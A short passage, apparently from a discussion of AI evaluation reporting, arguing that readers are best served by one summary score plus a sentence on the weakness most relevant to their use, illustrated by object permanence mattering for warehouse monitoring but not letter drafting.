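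A single number and one sentence about the weakness most likely to matter for the reader's decision would probably be enough for most readers, provided they can look up the full profile. That weakness may not be the lowest score. Poor object permanence, for example, matters to a firm that wants a system to monitor a warehouse but not to one that wants help drafting letters.
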